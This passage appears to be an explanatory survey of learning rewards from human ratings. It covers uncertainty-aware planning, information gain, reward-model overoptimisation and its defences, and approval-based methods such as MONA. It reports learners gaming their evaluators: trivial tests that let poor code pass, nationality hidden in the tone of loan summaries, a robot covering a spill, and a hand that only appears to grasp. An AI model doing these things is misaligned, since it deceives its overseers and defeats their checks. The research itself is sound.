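To take both goals into account, the robot averages each corridor's cost over the two rooms, weighted by its belief. Now suppose that any trip of more than five steps also misses a deadline, which costs as much as ten extra steps:

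| Corridor | Cost for kitchen / laboratory | Expected cost | Cost with the deadline | Expected cost with the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 / 6 | 3.6 | 2 / 16 | 7.6 |
| B | 4 / 4 | 4.0 | 4 / 4 | 4.0 |
| C | 6 / 2 | 4.4 | 16 / 2 | 10.4 |

Without the deadline, the robot takes A under both methods. With it, a robot that acts only on the likelier goal still takes A, because A is the best way to the kitchen. A robot that averages over both goals takes B because B always gets it there on time, even though B isn't the best way to either room.

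*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues for using the single most likely reward function, because averaging many can produce behaviour inconsistent with the person's own. Corridor B is an example, since nobody who wanted either room would choose it. This is a good reason not to average when the aim is to describe how someone normally behaves, as in anomaly detection. But the robot is trying to serve someone whose goal it doesn't know, and B is the better choice for that.

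Averaging also ignores risk. As *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) points out, maximising expected reward over many possible reward functions is the same as planning with their mean, so how widely they vary around that mean doesn't affect the plan. In an example from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner can cross a tile whose reward it doesn't know or go around it. Using the mean reward, it values crossing at 8.0 and going around at 5.2. When it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing drops to 2.7 and it goes around.

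*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) found a similar problem in the video game Breakout. A policy that did nothing had a high expected return under the learned distribution. This can happen when a learned reward function gives a small positive reward at every step, because the rewards add up over a long game. But the policy's return at the fifth percentile was much lower than that of a policy that averaged only 2 points per game.

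The most cautious method plans for the worst goal on the list. At the fork, this favours B even without a deadline, and would still do so if the robot were 99% sure the goal was the kitchen, when A would take only 2.04 steps on average. Subtracting two standard deviations is less rigid, favouring B when the robot is 60% sure and A when it is 99% sure. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a learner that copies a demonstrator where it is unsure of the goal and tries to do better where it is confident. A learner that has only ratings could copy its own best-rated behaviour instead.

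### Behaviour determines what the ratings reveal

Corridor B is safe, but if the evaluator rates actions by how close they are to the best behaviour, she is equally likely to praise the robot for taking it whichever room she wants. A robot that always takes B therefore learns nothing about her goal.

The usual measure of what a rating can teach is its *information gain*, the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty:

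$$I = H(\text{goal}) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{rating}}\big[H(\text{goal} \mid \text{rating})\big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With the lenient standard used earlier ($c = 3$) and no deadline, a rating of A gives 0.40 bits of information, a rating of C gives 0.38 and a rating of B gives none. A also has the lowest expected cost, so the robot can choose the most informative option without raising its expected cost.

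With the deadline, trying A raises the robot's average regret for that trip from 4.0 to 7.6. But an evaluator who wanted the laboratory would almost never praise A, since its regret would now be 14. Her rating would therefore almost settle which goal she has, and cut the average regret of each later trip from 4.0 to about 2.4. This makes trying A worthwhile if the robot expects at least three more trips. Trying A on a day without a deadline would be better still.

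The learner should also check whether the information would change its actions. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a learner trying to estimate the reward precisely may investigate situations it already has enough information to avoid. Suppose the robot can't tell whether the evaluator wants the kitchen or a pantry next to it. If corridor A is the quickest way to both, the robot can choose A without finding out which.

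Some methods choose what to show the evaluator from the learner's past behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an algorithm that had people compare the clips it was most uncertain about. It learned a backflip from about 900 answers, which took a person less than an hour to give. Kharyal and colleagues sort the learner's latest 50 attempts by predicted return, then draw a third of the clips from the top 30% and the rest from the remainder. Choosing among past attempts doesn't require extra bad behaviour, but the evaluator can't rate a corridor the robot has never tried.

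A robot can also design new behaviour for its questions. In the study by Merker and colleagues, for example, the robot uses information gain to choose questions about the parts of a task that a person taught poorly.

But a robot that chooses questions only for how informative they are can look as if it isn't learning. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the most informative questions involve behaviours the robot expects her to like equally. Under their model, these behaviours earn almost no reward once the robot's estimate is nearly right, so she sees no progress even though the estimate is improving. Their alternative generates many candidate behaviours around the robot's best guess, sorts them into clusters and shows her the centre of each. The robot then moves its guess towards the behaviours she ranks highest.

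In a test, 100 simulated users ranked four behaviours in each of 30 rounds. The new method showed better behaviour than pure information-seeking did at every task size. Its estimates of the users' preferences were less accurate when preferences depended on 4 or 8 features, but more accurate with 16 or 32.

Exploration can also change the ratings. If the evaluator rates the robot on improvement and it spends a week taking corridor C to gather information, C becomes its usual route. She may then start praising B even if she wants the kitchen.

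### A good fit can still lead to bad behaviour

A learned reward function can predict every available rating well and still be wrong about behaviour that nobody has rated. Optimising for the highest predicted reward makes this worse because it favours behaviour whose reward the function overestimates.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a system with three possible outputs. The system produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their learned rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Because the third output is so rare, learned reward correlates positively with quality across the system's ordinary output, even though the third output has the highest learned reward and the lowest quality.

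Suppose the system now generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, a method known as best-of-$n$ sampling. The averages are:

| Outputs to choose from | Predicted reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A little optimisation helps because it selects the first output over the second. More optimisation makes the third output likely to appear among the candidates, and the system keeps that output whenever it appears.

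In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved that if the training data covers every situation, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But how low the error must be depends on how often the rarest situations occur in the data. For any fixed level of error above zero, there are data distributions under which a reward function with that error leads to a policy with high regret. The proof assigns a very high predicted reward to bad behaviour that the data almost never contains, which changes which policy looks best while barely affecting the average error.

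Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a person would have to tell a very capable learner to make a fixed goal safe. Their goals score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. Under their assumptions, the information that the learned goal must contain about the true one is at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\; D\big(v \,\|\, u\big).$$

Here $v$ is the lowest value that counts as safe, and $u$ is roughly the value the learner would achieve by optimising an arbitrary goal. $D$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $v$ and $u$, and $p$ is the learner's highest chance of bringing about any particular outcome it aims for. If $v = 0.5$, $u = 0.01$ and $p$ is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, while a rating of "good" or "bad" supplies at most one bit.

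The bound is so large because the theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. In practice, someone who dislikes one coffee spill probably dislikes most of them. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. The theorem also doesn't cover a learner that keeps receiving feedback.

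### Measured curves

To measure the effect, researchers need to know the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human evaluator with a large AI model and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller models on its judgements, then optimised a language model against the smaller models' predictions. As optimisation continued, the true reward first rose and then fell.

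If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the true score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

for best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning respectively. The constant $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly errors overtake it. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

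More training data and larger reward models raised the true score. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. Correcting for a bias towards long answers didn't remove the decline.

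Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a learner can safely optimise with a given amount of feedback. For $M$ comparisons and a maximum divergence of $K$, they prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The limit on divergence should therefore grow in proportion to $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by a factor of only about 1.4. The predicted growth with $M$ fitted the results well in experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a simulated evaluator, but a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model.

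The true score doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a learned reward is too high by the same amount for every output, choosing the best of $n$ outputs does no harm. The harm depends on whether optimisation favours the outputs that the learner overrates most.

At the other extreme, *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an early decline in the accuracy of a language model trained on legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward used for training rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 0.43. The model's answers had become 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

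The curves from Gao and colleagues and from Aouad and colleagues probably understate the problem when the evaluators are people. Both groups used simulated evaluators that judge by the true reward, apart from random noise that Aouad and colleagues added in some tests. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out cases where people's judgements differ from what they actually want, such as when they approve of a robot hand that only appears to grasp a ball.

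### What the defences assume and cost

| Defence | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep collecting ratings as behaviour changes | The evaluator can judge the new behaviour | Her time, and some bad behaviour before she rates it |
| Stay close to rated behaviour | The original behaviour is safe and small changes are harmless | Improvements that require very different behaviour |
| Penalise uncertainty | The learner is unsure wherever it is wrong | Good options that are unfamiliar |
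| Stop early | Someone can tell when the true reward peaks | Any improvement after that point |

Collecting new ratings has the best experimental support. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds in which a simulated evaluator compared a language model's latest outputs and the learner updated its reward model. After one round, strong optimisation pushed the true score below zero. After later rounds the true score stayed positive, although most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

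The best method combined the data from all rounds and restarted the language model from its original version each time. Models that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. Restarting discards any useful behaviour the model had learned, which limits how far the model can improve.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty for moving away from the original policy worked like stopping training early. It didn't improve the true score at any given distance from that policy, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

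A small divergence from the original policy doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Better Call Reward*, the measured KL divergence was still below 0.01 when accuracy had fallen to 0.33. Gao and colleagues note that a tiny but well-targeted change can alter behaviour a lot, and Fluri and colleagues prove that the problem they study can persist even when a penalty keeps the learner close to its original policy. However, Marklund and colleagues prove that pursuing a learned goal weakly enough can lead to better results than no optimisation, even if the goal contains very little information.

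Stopping early is simple once someone knows where the true reward peaks. Finding that peak takes fresh ratings, because the predicted reward keeps rising after the true reward starts to fall. The formula from Aouad and colleagues shows how the limit should grow with the amount of data, but a designer would still have to measure its starting value.

A learner can penalise uncertainty by training several reward models and using the lowest of their predictions. Wolf and colleagues found that this worked much better with larger reward models, almost matching the results from combining all the data. Averaging the predictions of smaller models brought no significant gain over using the latest one. Neither method helps when all the models make the same mistake. If every rater overlooked the security vulnerabilities in some code, the reward models might all give it a high score.

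None of these defences corrects a false rating rule, because the learner will misread new ratings in the same way as the old ones.

### Predicting approval instead of a goal

A learner could avoid inferring a goal by predicting how much the evaluator would approve of each action and taking the one with the highest predicted approval. It would not need a formula for how a goal produces ratings, but it would still have to base its predictions on whatever her ratings depend on. If she judges improvement, for example, that includes the learner's own usual behaviour.

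The two approaches can disagree even when they use the same evidence. Under the closeness rule without the deadline, the evaluator says "good" with probability 0.68 for A, 0.73 for B and 0.54 for C. A robot that maximises approval therefore takes B, while one that minimises the expected number of steps takes A. The choices differ because "good" counts the same for a perfect trip as for an acceptable one.

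In *Learn policies or goals?* on Arbital, Paul Christiano defends predicting approval against three objections. One is that a goal should be easier to learn because it is often the simplest description of good behaviour. He replies that a learner seeking approval can infer the evaluator's goal to help predict her approval, then ignore that goal whenever it predicts that she would object to the result.

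Another objection is that data about how the world works and what people want is plentiful, while judgements of individual decisions are expensive to collect. Christiano answers that the learner can use the plentiful data too, and needs only enough judgements to confirm a few general ideas, such as that people approve of actions that lead to what they want.

The third objection is that such a learner could never make better decisions than its evaluator can judge. Christiano proposes letting the evaluator consult another AI system trained in the same way, which works only if the two together are capable enough to evaluate the learner's actions. He adds that inferring goals has a similar unsolved problem, because the learner must separate what people want from their mistakes.

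His first two replies reduce the practical difference between the approaches, since a good predictor of approval may have to infer goals anyway. Predicting approval still has the advantage that a learner can check its predictions by asking for ratings, whereas it can never observe the goal. But accurate predictions reproduce the evaluator's mistakes. If she wants the robot to reach the laboratory but tends to praise long trips, a robot that correctly predicts her praise will take A, the slowest route there.

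In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a version in which approval replaces long-term planning. The evaluator scores each step by how useful she expects it to be, and the learner, like TAMER, maximises only the score for its current step. Farquhar and colleagues use this restriction to stop the learner from taking one step in order to make a later step look good.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. A model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

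In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to decide whether to approve it. The correct decisions depended on nationality, which the model was not supposed to use. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this when the researchers based the approval score on the summary itself, but the hidden signals returned when they based it on the decision that followed.

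Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may reduce performance, because a learner won't discover good strategies that its evaluator can't recognise. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. In 2025 they didn't recommend the method for current systems, whose mistakes they considered less dangerous.

MONA also doesn't help when a single step is enough to mislead the evaluator. A coffee robot trained with MONA has no reason to hurry and then hide the spill if the evaluator knows that hurrying causes spills. But if coffee is already on the floor, the robot will still cover it with a mat, because she approves of what looks like a clean floor.
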